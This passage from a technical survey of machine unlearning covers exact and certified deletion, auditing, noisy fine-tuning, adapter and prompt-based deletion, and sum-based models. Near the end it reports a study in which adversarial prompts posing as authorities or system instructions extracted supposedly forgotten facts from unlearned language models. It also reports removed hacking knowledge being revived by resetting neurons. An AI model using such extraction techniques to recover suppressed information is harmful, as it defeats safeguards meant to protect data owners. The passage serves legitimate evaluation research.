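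An auditor who can repeat the computation exactly can reject any difference, so only a perfect forgery would work. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding a perfect forgery made of valid images is computationally infeasible, even for simple models. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves, under certain conditions on the data, that a randomly drawn record is extremely unlikely to work as a forgery unless someone designed the data for it. Baluta's *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* describes a test of whether any two training samples could produce the same update at a given step.

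A trace-preserving log also lets an auditor check the model after a deletion, if the operator publishes the log's hash before anyone requests one. The original plan, the starting checkpoint and the forget set then determine a single correct result, so the auditor can replay the run and compare the final weights with the model in use. An operator who had kept the old model would fail the check. The timing matters because, as Abdullah X points out, a hash gives no protection against an operator who can replace both the file and the hash. Even an early hash can't show that the operator logged the original run honestly or has erased the deleted records from backups.

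A full audit takes as much computation as the replay itself. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reduces this by sealing the records of a fine-tuning run and replaying only selected intervals. The replayed intervals matched bit for bit in tests on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. But replaying fewer intervals lowers the chance of catching fraud. An operator who kept the old weights would need to fake at least one interval, and an auditor who replayed a random tenth of the intervals could have only a one-in-ten chance of finding the fake.

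An operator could in principle use cryptography to prove that a computation was correct without anyone repeating it or seeing the data. But *ZK-APEX* (2025) notes that existing proofs of exact unlearning have to cover a full retraining, which makes them impractical to generate.

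## Guarantees that allow a small, bounded difference from retraining

An exact method has to eliminate even a tiny difference from retraining, such as the gap between the restarted solver's 3.002 and the fresh run's 2.997 on the numbers 2 and 4. The alternative is to accept a small difference, prove a limit on its size and mask it with random noise. Ginart and colleagues proposed a relaxed definition of deletion along these lines, and *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) presents a working method based on the same idea, called certified removal.

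### What epsilon and delta measure

Let $R_A(D, A(D), F)$ be the model after the operator has deleted the forget set $F$, and let $S$ be any set of models. The deletion procedure gives $(\epsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every dataset, forget set and $S$,

$$\Pr[R_A(D, A(D), F) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in S] + \delta,$$

$$\Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[R_A(D, A(D), F) \in S] + \delta.$$

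The first inequality limits how much more often the procedure can produce any kind of model than retraining would, and the second limits how much less often. Suppose retraining yields model V once in 100 runs, and $\delta$ is 0.00001. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the deletion procedure may yield V between 0.90% and 1.11% of the time. With $\epsilon = 1$, the range is 0.37% to 2.72%.

Epsilon also limits what an observer can learn from the updated model. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the operator deleted a record and that the record was never there. When $\delta = 0$, seeing the model can raise their confidence in either possibility to at most 52.5% if $\epsilon = 0.1$, 73% if $\epsilon = 1$ and 99.3% if $\epsilon = 5$. Delta allows for rare failures, so a procedure that published the deleted record once in 100,000 runs could still satisfy the definition with $\delta = 0.00001$.

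If $\epsilon = \delta = 0$, the two inequalities together imply that the probabilities are equal for every $S$. This is Ginart and colleagues' equality in distribution, so exact unlearning is a special case of the bounded guarantee. Retraining from scratch satisfies this equality.

Two models can have almost the same weights and still fail the definition badly. A deterministic restart always ends at 3.002 and a fresh run never does, so the inequalities hold only if $\delta = 1$, which guarantees nothing. Guo and colleagues give a regression example in which one weight is exactly zero unless a certain record was in the data. If deletion leaves this weight tiny but not zero, the weight still reveals that the record was there.

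Random noise makes closeness count. If the operator adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to two models that are a distance $\Delta$ apart, the results satisfy both inequalities with

$$\epsilon = \frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)},$$

a formula that Neel and colleagues use. The two runs above are 0.0049 apart. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 and $\delta = 0.00001$, epsilon is about 0.24.

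The inequalities come from differential privacy, which applies them to a different pair of models. Differential privacy compares the model trained with a record to the model trained without it, and requires the two to be nearly indistinguishable. Certified removal allows the original model to depend heavily on the record, as long as the updated model does not. A differentially private model therefore satisfies certified removal with the same $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, without any update. The converse is false, since a nearest-neighbour classifier can delete a record exactly but is not private. Guo and colleagues place certified removal between retraining, which takes a lot of computation, and differential privacy, which usually reduces accuracy a lot.

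### One Newton step away from the deleted record

Guo and colleagues study linear models with a convex loss and a penalty on large weights:

$$L(w; D) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w^\top x_i, y_i) + \frac{\lambda n}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

The penalty makes the loss strongly convex, so there is one minimum, $w^*$, where the gradient is zero. Suppose the operator deletes one record. Let $g$ be the gradient at $w^*$ of that record's loss plus its share of the penalty. The total gradient at $w^*$ is zero, so the gradient of the retained loss there is $-g$.

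A Newton step approximates the loss around the current weights by a quadratic function and moves to that function's minimum. The approximation uses the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the retained loss at $w^*$. The updated weights are

$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1} g.$$

If the loss is quadratic, the approximation is exact, so the step gives the same weight as retraining. For example, fitting one weight to the numbers 2, 4 and 9 with squared distance as the loss and no penalty gives $w^* = 5$. The deleted record, 9, has a gradient of $2(5 - 9) = -8$, and the two remaining records each have a second derivative of 2, for a total of 4. The new weight is $5 - 8/4 = 3$, the mean of 2 and 4.

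Other losses leave a remainder. An example is logistic regression, again without the penalty, with no inputs and a single weight that estimates the log-odds of a positive label. The retained data are six positive and three negative records, and the deleted record may have been positive or negative.

| Deleted record | Old weight | After the Newton step | After retraining | Leftover gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
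| Positive | 0.8473 | 0.6886 | 0.6931 | −0.009 |
| Negative | 0.4055 | 0.6832 | 0.6931 | −0.020 |

The updated weights are close to the retrained ones, but anyone who knows the retained data can tell the deleted record's label from the last digits of the updated weights.

For losses whose slope on any record is at most $C$ and whose second derivative changes at a rate of at most $\gamma$, with inputs of length at most 1, Guo and colleagues prove that the leftover gradient after one deletion has length at most

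$$\frac{4\gamma C^2}{\lambda^2 (n-1)}.$$

A quadratic loss has a constant second derivative, so $\gamma = 0$ and the bound is zero. For logistic regression, $\gamma = 1/4$ and $C = 1$, so with a million records and $\lambda = 0.01$ the bound is 0.01.

### Hiding the remainder and counting it

To hide the remainder, the operator adds a term $b^\top w$ to the loss before training, where $b$ is a random vector. Exact retraining with the same $b$ would find weights at which the gradient of the loss on the retained data, plus $b$, equals zero. The Newton step finds weights at which that sum equals a small remainder $u$. Exact retraining would give these same weights if the random vector were $b - u$.

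Suppose $b$ is 0.5 and the leftover is −0.009. The updated model is then exactly the one that retraining would have produced with a random term of 0.509. If the numbers in $b$ vary widely, 0.5 and 0.509 are almost equally likely, so an observer can hardly tell the updated model from a retrained one.

The leftovers add up as deletions arrive one after another. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, their total may reach

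$$\frac{\sigma\epsilon}{c}, \qquad c = \sqrt{2\ln(1.5/\delta)}.$$

For $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, the budget for the leftovers is $0.23\sigma$. The operator keeps a running total of the bounds on the leftovers and retrains from scratch with a new $b$ if the next deletion would push the total over this budget.

The general bound would exhaust the budget quickly, so Guo and colleagues use the data to compute a separate bound for each deletion. On images of handwritten digits, this bound was several orders of magnitude lower than the general one but still far above the true leftover. Removing typical 3s and 8s required only small updates, while removing oddly shaped digits required large ones and used more of the budget.

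They timed removals on four tasks:

| Task | What the linear model was trained on | Training | One removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling 3 from 8 (MNIST) | The images themselves | 15.6 s | 0.04 s |
| Types of scene (LSUN) | Features from a network trained on public images | 124 s | 0.48 s |
| Film reviews (SST) | Features from a network trained on public text | 61.5 s | 0.07 s |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Features from a differentially private network | 1.5 h | 0.27 s |

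On LSUN, with about a million images, a model without support for deletion reached 88.6% accuracy. A model that could handle more than 10,000 removals before retraining, at $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, reached 83.3%. The stronger penalty and the random term cause this loss, and both apply from the start, so the operator loses about five points of accuracy even if nobody ever asks for deletion.

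For the house-number test, Guo and colleagues had no public data to learn features from, so they trained a feature network with differential privacy and put a linear model with certified removal on top. At an $\epsilon$ of about 0.1, this combination scored 71.2%, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

The method is also impractical for models with many weights, because inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $d^3$ operations for $d$ weights. That is manageable for a linear model with a few thousand weights but not for a network with millions.

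### A few gradient steps, then noise

Neel and colleagues' *Descent-to-Delete* uses gradient steps instead of the Hessian. After each deletion request, the operator starts from the previous model, takes a fixed number of gradient steps on the retained data, and adds Gaussian noise to the copy released to users. Taking more steps brings the model closer to the retrained one, so less noise is needed to hide the remaining difference.

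For a strongly convex loss with $m = 1$ and $M = 9$, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by at most 0.8. If the dataset has 100,000 records, each with a loss of slope at most 1, then ten steps per deletion keep the updated and retrained models within 0.0000096 of each other before noise is added. For $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, each weight then needs noise with a standard deviation of about 0.000047. With 20 steps, the noise can be ten times smaller.

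The saving over retraining is modest. If the weights lie in a region of diameter 2, the theorem requires 62 steps for a fresh run to get close enough to the minimum, compared with ten for the update. A good starting point saves only about 50 steps because gradient descent on such a loss approaches the minimum quickly. If the operator wants a very accurate model and takes hundreds of steps per deletion, those 50 steps are a small fraction of the total.

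In the basic version, the operator publishes the noisy model but secretly keeps the noiseless one as the starting point for the next deletion. This hidden state may still reveal deleted records, so the guarantee holds only against observers who see just the published models. Neel and colleagues call unlearning "perfect" if the guarantee also covers the stored state. To achieve this, the operator restarts from the noisy published model and takes extra steps to undo the effect of the noise. Only this version satisfies Ginart and colleagues' rule that saved data count as part of the model. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, Neel and colleagues add a penalty, and their analysis then requires a hidden state.

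Someone who compared the ridge regression models released before and after an exact deletion could calculate the deleted record. *Descent-to-Delete* adds fresh noise to both releases, and the pair satisfies differential privacy with $2\epsilon$ and $2\delta$. An approximate deletion can therefore protect the person who leaves better than many exact methods do, at least from observers who see only a few releases.

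### How many deletions a model can absorb

*Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) defines the deletion capacity as the largest number of records an operator can delete while the model's expected loss on new data stays within 0.01 of the best possible. For convex losses, the paper's method has a capacity of at least order $n/d^{1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of records and $d$ the number of weights. Differential privacy alone guarantees order $n/d^{1/2}$.

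The difference comes from the amount of noise. Deleting $k$ records moves the minimum by a distance of order $k/n$. An algorithm that ignores which records are leaving has to hide the whole move. Sekhari and colleagues first take a Newton step like Guo's, computed from the records that are leaving, which reduces the remaining error to order $k^2/n^2$. Noise in $d$ weights has a total length about $\sqrt{d}$ times its size in one weight. Keeping that length below a constant gives

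$$\sqrt{d}\,\frac{k}{n} \le \text{constant} \;\Rightarrow\; k \lesssim \frac{n}{d^{1/2}}, \qquad\qquad \sqrt{d}\,\frac{k^2}{n^2} \le \text{constant} \;\Rightarrow\; k \lesssim \frac{n}{d^{1/4}}.$$

For a million records, leaving out the constants and logarithms, the capacities are:

| Weights | Differential privacy alone | Newton step and noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 316,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
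| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 32,000 |

The operator does not need to keep the training data, because the update uses only the model, the stored Hessian and the record to be deleted, which the person requesting deletion supplies. But the Hessian has $d^2$ entries for a model with $d$ weights, or a trillion entries for a model with a million weights.

Exact deletion, too, can remove only a limited amount of data before predictions become too inaccurate. Sekhari and colleagues consider estimating the average of fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1. If a dataset has 500 of each and 100 people with a 1 withdraw, exact deletion moves the estimate from 0.5 to 0.444, which is a worse prediction for new flips. Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some problems no method can delete more than a certain fraction of the dataset and still predict new data accurately, even with access to all the retained data.

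Guo and colleagues compare the updated model with the output of the original learning algorithm, whereas Sekhari and colleagues compare it with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy procedure with nothing to delete. Under the second definition, the learning algorithm itself needs no noise, but the updated model is only guaranteed to resemble a noisy retrained model, which may be less accurate than an ordinary one.

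### Why the relaxation did not reach deep networks by itself

These three methods no longer require exact equality with the retrained model, but they still assume convexity. To choose how much noise to add, an operator needs a proven limit on the distance between the updated and retrained models. When the loss has a single minimum, both models must be near it, which limits the distance between them. In a neural network, retraining may end near a different minimum, and the proofs then give no limit. Guo and colleagues list non-convex losses as unsupported, and Sekhari and colleagues leave them for future work.

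SISA already offered exact deletion for deep networks in 2019. Guo and colleagues describe it as certified removal with $\epsilon = 0$. Probabilistic guarantees at first provided faster deletion only for models whose training loss had a single minimum.

*Variance-Reduced (ε, δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2026) proves that using the deleted records' gradients in the update, as well as to set the noise, makes unlearning faster. The proof still requires a strongly convex loss.

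Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) report in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* that earlier methods for non-convex losses all assumed a smooth loss, meaning that its slope changes at a limited rate, and most required knowing that limit in advance. Some also assumed a unique minimum. In practice, these conditions rule out most neural networks.

### Fine-tuning with noise

Koloskova and colleagues make no assumption about the loss and limit the weights and gradients directly. Their main method has three steps:

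1. Scale the old model's weights down, if necessary, so that together they have length at most $C_0$.
2. Take a number of gradient steps on the retained data. In each step, cap the length of the gradient at $C_1$, shrink the weights slightly and add Gaussian noise.
3. Stop adding noise and fine-tune normally on the retained data.

The proof compares the procedure with an identical run that starts from a retrained model. After the first step, the two sets of weights are at most $2C_0$ apart, whatever the shape of the loss. The cap on the gradients limits how far each later step can push them apart, and the noise gradually hides the difference. The final fine-tuning never uses the deleted records, so it cannot weaken the guarantee.

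Koloskova and colleagues tested networks with about 4,000 weights on MNIST and 20,000 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They deleted a random 10% of the records with $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 40% accuracy after 10 passes through the data, while retraining reached 18%. It took 23 passes to reach 50% accuracy, compared with 30 for retraining. The noisy phase lasted fewer than 100 steps and reduced accuracy almost to zero in the example they show, but fine-tuning quickly restored it. They conclude that some of what the old model had learned survived the noise.

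Their published settings make that doubtful. With a step size of 0.01 and a shrinkage factor of 50, each noisy step halves the weights, so after 30 steps less than a billionth of their original size remains. Each step also adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to all 20,000 weights. This noise has a total length of about 35, compared with at most 20 for the old weights. The noisy weights may have been a better starting point than the baseline's random ones.

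Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, give a general argument that supports the same conclusion. The guarantee holds for any two starting models within the length limit, including one with random weights. Suppose the procedure fails to reach the desired accuracy 1% of the time when it starts from the old model. With $\epsilon = 1$, it fails at most about 2.7% of the time when it starts from random weights. If the procedure is much faster than retraining, running it from random weights is itself a faster way to retrain. A procedure with a guarantee this broad therefore cannot be both accurate and much faster than the best possible retraining.

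The noise also does more damage in larger models because its total length grows with the square root of the number of weights. When Dolgova and Stich applied the method to ViT-Tiny, a small image-recognition network, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and had not recovered after 300 further steps.

They change the method in two ways. First, they divide the weights into blocks and add noise to one block at a time, so each step disturbs the model less. Second, they replace the limit $2C_0$ with an estimate of the distance between the original and retrained models. This excludes random starting weights and allows much less noise. In a test that deleted one whole class of CIFAR-10 images, the updated model scored 83.37% after 0.85 minutes, and retraining scored 86.14% after 46.37 minutes.

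The second change weakens the guarantee by making it depend on a measurement. Dolgova and Stich used ten pairs of training runs, with and without the records to be deleted, to estimate the distance. Ten pairs are too few to show how often rare cases exceed the estimate, and a different kind of deletion requires a new estimate. The largest network whose size they state has 4.36 million weights, less than a thousandth of the number in a small modern language model.

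Existing proofs may require more noise than necessary. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) looks for evidence that unlearned models differ from their reference and converts it into a lower bound on $\epsilon$. For a variant of Koloskova and colleagues' method, this bound was close to zero even when the certified $\epsilon$ was 100,000, which offers no meaningful protection. Either the proofs greatly overestimate $\epsilon$ or the audit misses real differences. For convex losses, the lower bound was much closer to the certified value, which suggests that the audit can detect differences at least in simple models.

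Fitting the noise to the record being removed can reduce it further, since most records have less influence than the worst case. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) does this, but when training itself uses noise, it gives a complete proof only for ridge regression. It identifies the behaviour of non-linear training as the main obstacle for deep networks.

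### Language models and methods without a bound

The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) finds no method that gives practical formal guarantees for large language models. Developers mostly rely on heuristic unlearning, such as gradient ascent and NPO, whose results can depend on the order of training. Van Waerebeke and colleagues report that such heuristics outperform certified methods on popular benchmarks. Benchmark scores cover only the questions tested, so they don't bound the difference from retraining.

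*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), a study by Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested how much that matters. Microsoft Research presented it in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (November 2026). The researchers used one model with 3 billion parameters and TOFU, the questions about invented authors on which Abdullah X had tested replay. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) explains that in this benchmark a model first learns about all 200 authors and then has to forget some. Because the authors are invented, the model can't have learned about them in pretraining.

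The study compared six unlearning methods, four that change the weights and two that work through the prompt. Besides plain questions, the researchers used prompts designed to extract the forgotten facts, for example by posing as an authority or imitating a system instruction. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成* that 72.8% to 84.3% of attempts succeeded against the four methods that change the weights, compared with 87.5% for a model that had not unlearned anything. Multiple-choice prompts worked least well, at 45% to 70%.

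Plain questions in seven other languages recovered the facts in only 33 of 1,116 attempts. Those questions were not designed as attacks, so the result does not show that other languages are safer. An automated judge decided which answers counted as recoveries, and *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* calls the resulting rate a "meaningful, although imperfect" signal.

These rates show how unlearned models compare with the original model, but exact deletion is defined by comparison with a retrained one. A model never trained on a fact can still answer correctly if the prompt contains hints or answer options, so retraining might not bring the rate down to zero. But the facts are invented, so a model trained without them would have little basis for answering correctly. Rates within 15 points of the original model's are therefore strong evidence that the unlearned models retained most of the information.

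An Anthropic study examined 23 models after training to remove their knowledge of hacking. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), some did hardly better than chance when choosing among lettered answers. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model gave to the answers written out in full. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. In several models, resetting a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state restored some of the suppressed answers.

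Removing knowledge of hacking differs from deleting a record because the knowledge comes from many documents, so there is no fixed forget set for which retraining would define the right answer. The result still shows that a low test score can come from a small change that blocks the output but leaves the knowledge in place.

Tests of this kind can also overstate how much knowledge remains. Feng, Xu and colleagues show in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations give the model substantial new information, which may reteach it what it had forgotten. They also find that results vary considerably between tasks. Resetting neurons is open to a similar objection, because the restored values come from the model that still had the knowledge. However, a few dozen neurons can hold only a small part of that knowledge.

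Even a comparison with retrained models can mislead if it uses only averages. *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (Xiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) ran unlearning and retraining many times and compared the range of outputs for each record. Some heuristic methods matched retraining on average accuracy but differed from it quite a lot on individual deleted records, and an attacker could identify those records more easily.

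Their remedy, SALA, gives each record its own target. It steers the output on a deleted record towards that of a model that had not trained on it, and the output on a retained record towards that of a model that had. It reduced the average difference per record by up to 86.67% and comes with a proved limit on that difference. However, the limit applies to only one output score, so a deleted record could still affect the weights in ways that the score does not measure. The limit also assumes that the scores follow a bell curve and that the operator knows the right target for each record. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the formula gives a limit of about 0.10 under ideal conditions, and the measured difference was about 0.11.

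## Exact deletion beside a frozen pretrained model

An operator who needs a guarantee can still delete records exactly from a system built on a large pretrained network, as long as the network never learned from those records. The operator freezes the network's weights and uses the deletable data only to fit a small component beside it. That component can have one of the older structures, such as separate sub-models, stable clusters or sums.

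Let $E$ be the frozen network, $P$ the data it was pretrained on, and $h$ the small part trained on the deletable data $D$. Correcting only $h$ can delete a record exactly only if the record is not in $P$, because retraining without it would then leave $E$ unchanged. If the record is in both $D$ and $P$, retraining without it would produce a different $E$, so even a perfect correction of $h$ leaves the record's influence in $E$.

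A hospital can usually meet this condition with scans that have never left its archive. A company that adapts a model to public forum posts can't assume it meets the condition, and it can rarely check, because open-weight models seldom come with their full training data.

### Adapter layers that an operator can switch off

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a frozen network behaves. In LoRA, a common type, each frozen $d \times d$ weight matrix $\overline{W}$ receives a correction built from two much smaller matrices:

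$$W = \overline{W} + X^\top Y, \qquad X, Y \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times d}, \quad r \ll d.$$

With $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 16$, the correction has less than 1% as many weights as $\overline{W}$. Setting $X$ or $Y$ to zero restores the pretrained layer.

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, use this switch for deletion. Their method, S3T, divides the data into shards and slices like SISA, but assigns each slice to particular layers. Within a shard, training goes as follows:

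1. Train the adapter in the top layer on slice 1, with all other adapters off.
2. Freeze that adapter, switch on the one in the next layer down, and train it on slices 1 and 2.
3. Continue downwards until the last adapter has trained on all $L$ slices.

The adapter from stage $i$ therefore depends only on slices 1 to $i$. To delete a record from slice 3 of 5, the operator switches off adapters 3, 4 and 5 and keeps the first two. This takes no training, so the system can stay in service, and one saved model replaces SISA's $L$ checkpoints.

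The remaining adapters contain no trace of the record, but the shard has also lost everything it learned from the rest of slice 3 and from slices 4 and 5. Retraining on the retained data would have used those records. Switching layers off satisfies Ginart and colleagues' equality only if the learning algorithm $A$ includes a rule that drops any slice with a missing record, along with every slice after it. Otherwise, the result doesn't match retraining until the operator retrains.

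A deletion from slice 1 would leave the shard with no adapters. To postpone that, S3T trains several copies of each shard's model before release, each with the slices in a different order. The table shows which slices the four copies can still use after two deletions.

| Order of training | After a deletion from slice 1 | After another from slice 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | none |
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 4 |
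| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 4 | none |

The operator always uses the copy with the most slices left. Each slice comes first in one of the copies, so the shard keeps working until deletion requests have hit all four slices.

Slices that are more likely to lose records should come late. Suppose a request falls in slice 1 with probability 0.5, slice 2 with 0.4 and slice 3 with 0.1. In the order 1, 2, 3, the expected number of usable slices after one request is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. In the order 3, 2, 1, it is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4.

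Extra copies postpone full retraining less than one might hope. Suppose there are $m$ shards, requests are equally likely to hit any of the $mL$ slices, and the operator retrains everything once no shard has a working model. With $B$ orders per shard, each starting with a different slice, requests must hit $mB$ particular slices before that happens. The expected number of requests is

$$mL\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{mB}\right).$$

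With five shards of four slices each, this gives about 46 requests for one order and 72 for four. In an experiment by Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, a version of SISA that also fell back on earlier checkpoints ran out of models after about 40 requests, which is close to the first figure. Four times as much initial training therefore allows about 1.6 times as many deletions. Using more than $L$ orders doesn't postpone retraining any further, but it makes a good model more likely to survive in the meantime.

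Training the layers one after another hardly reduced accuracy. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tuned Llama 2 models to follow instructions and ran eight standard tests. On average, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 58.7% before tuning, 61.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 60.8% after S3T's layer-by-layer training. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 61.4%, 63.4% and 63.5%. Tuning added only about two points to either model's score, so a weaker tuning method would be hard to detect with these tests.

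On CIFAR-10, handling 1,000 deletions took 2.8 times as long with SISA as with S3T, and 25 times as long with retraining after every request. These times include swapping models and retraining, but not training the extra copies before release.

### Examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning

A language model can also learn a task from a few solved examples placed in the prompt before each question. This in-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, so deleting an example only means changing the prompt. However, *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning* (Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues, 2024) points out that the choice of examples may still depend on the deleted record, even if that record was never in the prompt.

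If the operator picks the prompt's examples at random, they only have to replace the deleted record if it was in the prompt. But on some tasks, choosing the examples more carefully gives better answers. One method converts every record to a list of numbers (an embedding), groups the embeddings into $k$ clusters and uses the record nearest each centre, so that the prompt covers different kinds of cases. Removing any record can shift the centres and change the selection, so exact deletion requires clustering the remaining records again.

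Muresanu and colleagues' method, ERASE, replaces the ordinary clustering with Ginart and colleagues' quantised k-means, whose rounded centres usually stay the same when a record is deleted. If they do, the operator only has to check whether the deleted record was the nearest to its centre and, if so, replace it with the next nearest. If a centre changes, the operator repeats the clustering, which is exact as long as it reuses the saved random shifts.

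For embeddings of 384 numbers and the lattice spacing of 0.05 that Muresanu and colleagues used, the general bound on the chance of having to repeat the clustering is above 1, and therefore uninformative, for any dataset with fewer than about 300,000 records. Some of their tasks had only a few hundred. Deletion is still efficient in practice because clustering a few hundred embeddings takes almost no computation compared with training a language model, however often it is repeated.

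The computation moves to prediction, because the model has to process the examples again with every question. On a task of judging whether statements about sport are plausible, adding two examples lengthened the average input from about 25 tokens to about 77.

| Method | Operations per deletion | Operations per question |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one model | 71 trillion | 7.0 billion |
| Fine-tuning four sharded models | 14 trillion | 27.9 billion |
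| Two examples in the prompt | about 0 | 20.7 billion |
| Four examples in the prompt | about 0 | 34.5 billion |

Muresanu and colleagues combine the two columns by asking how many questions per deletion request a method can answer before it uses more computation than fine-tuning one model and repeating the affected part. For two examples, that is

$$\frac{71 \times 10^{12}}{(20.7 - 7.0) \times 10^{9}} \approx 5{,}200.$$

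At UK Biobank's rate of about 80 deletion requests a year, the break-even point is about 1,100 questions a day. A busier service would use less computation if it fine-tuned a model and retrained it after each deletion request. The break-even point is lower for tasks with long examples. For one dialogue task, the published computation figures imply about 440 questions per deletion request, although the paper gives 40. Batching deletion requests also favours fine-tuning.

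Accuracy varied widely across the 15 tasks, which came from a collection chosen to be hard for language models. With three or four examples, ERASE matched sharded fine-tuning on several tasks but not on others, and Muresanu and colleagues could not predict which. They used the original LLaMA, so the two methods may compare differently on current models. *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2025), the version they published a year later, again describes the accuracy as similar to that of fine-tuning.

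### Sums of prediction errors

For classifying records or predicting a number, the deletable part can be a set of totals, as in Quantized Sufficient Statistics (QSS), a binning system by Tavory and colleagues at Meta. Its "schema" is a small base model and a rule for sorting embeddings into bins, and its "content" is the totals of prediction errors in each bin. The schema is built from a random sample of the records, typically 1% or less, and 0.5% in the main tests.

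To make a prediction, the system adds the average error of the matching bins to the base model's output:

$$\hat{y}(x) = g(x) + \alpha \sum_{m=1}^{\ell} \mu_{m,\,c_m(x)}.$$

Here $g$ is the base model, $c_m(x)$ is the bin for input $x$ at level $m$, $\mu$ is the average error in that bin, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The first level sorts inputs coarsely. Each later level sorts them by what the earlier bins did not capture and corrects the remaining error.

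This brings back the problem that made subtraction fail for gradient descent, because the second level's errors depend on the first level's averages, which change with every deletion. QSS avoids it by also counting how many records share each pair of bins. Suppose first-level bin P holds records a, b and c, on which the base model's errors are 3, 1 and 2, and bin R holds records d and e, with errors 5 and 1. The averages are 2 for P and 3 for R. At the second level, a and d share a bin, Q.

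For Q, the operator stores the sum of the original errors, which is 8, and the number of records from P and from R, which is one each. The leftover error in Q is 8 − 2 − 3 = 3. If b's owner asks for deletion, P's average rises to 5/2 = 2.5 and the leftover error in Q becomes 8 − 2.5 − 3 = 2.5. Working through a and d again would give the same result, but the operator doesn't need to look at either. The shortcut works because the later errors depend on the earlier averages only through subtraction.

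Deleting a record from the schema's sample still requires a full rebuild, so with a sample of share $\rho$, the expected time for a deletion is

$$(1 - \rho)\,t_{\text{subtract}} + \rho\,t_{\text{rebuild}}.$$

On Jigsaw, a set of 1.4 million online comments, a rebuild takes 44 seconds. About one deletion request in 200 triggers a rebuild, so rebuilds average 0.22 seconds per request, which is nearly all of the expected deletion time. On HIGGS, a set of 11 million particle physics records, a rebuild takes almost an hour. An operator can keep several copies of the system with different samples, so that the others stay in service while one is rebuilding. With three copies, a single deletion takes all of them out of service about once in eight million requests.

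#### Deleting a label or a whole record

The stricter version, QSS-E, can delete whole records. The looser one, QSS-L, uses every input in setting the bins and can delete only labels. For example, QSS-L could meet a patient's request to delete a diagnosis but not a request to delete the scan.

Subtraction can't remove an input from QSS-L because the bins are very sensitive to small changes in the data. When Tavory and colleagues removed 100 of 162,770 celebrity photographs and refitted the bins, the combination of bins changed for every remaining photograph.

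Tavory and colleagues compared QSS-L with SISA on 15 datasets, using five shards and the same frozen features. QSS-L was more accurate on four datasets and no more than two percentage points behind on seven others. On the 13 tasks with few classes, its expected deletion time was 4 to 483 times shorter than SISA's.

| Dataset | Records | Base model alone | QSS-L | SISA | Expected deletion, QSS-L | Deletion, SISA |
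|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw (comments) | 1.4 million | 92.3% | 92.4% | 92.7% | 0.2 s | 109 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 53,000 | 81.4% | 94.4% | 92.1% | 0.07 s | 3.1 s |
| MiniBooNE (physics) | 130,000 | 90.3% | 91.2% | 94.3% | 0.2 s | 17.5 s |
| HIGGS (physics) | 11 million | 72.8% | 73.0% | 74.0% | 17.6 s | 114 s |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 51,000 | 78.5% | 85.4% | 83.5% | 0.3 s | 1.2 s |

The largest speed-up, on Jigsaw, is also the least useful. The base model alone was only a tenth of a point less accurate than the full system, so the operator could have discarded 99.5% of the records and had almost nothing left to delete. The stored totals improve accuracy more on MNIST and SST-2.

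Using five shards for SISA also favours QSS-L on speed. In a separate test on SST-2, increasing SISA's shards from 5 to 200 made retraining one shard about 56 times faster and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. On Covertype, a set of forest maps, the same increase made retraining 132 times faster and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. QSS-L was 4 times faster than five-shard SISA on SST-2 and 23 times faster on Covertype, so SISA with more shards might well have been faster than QSS-L.

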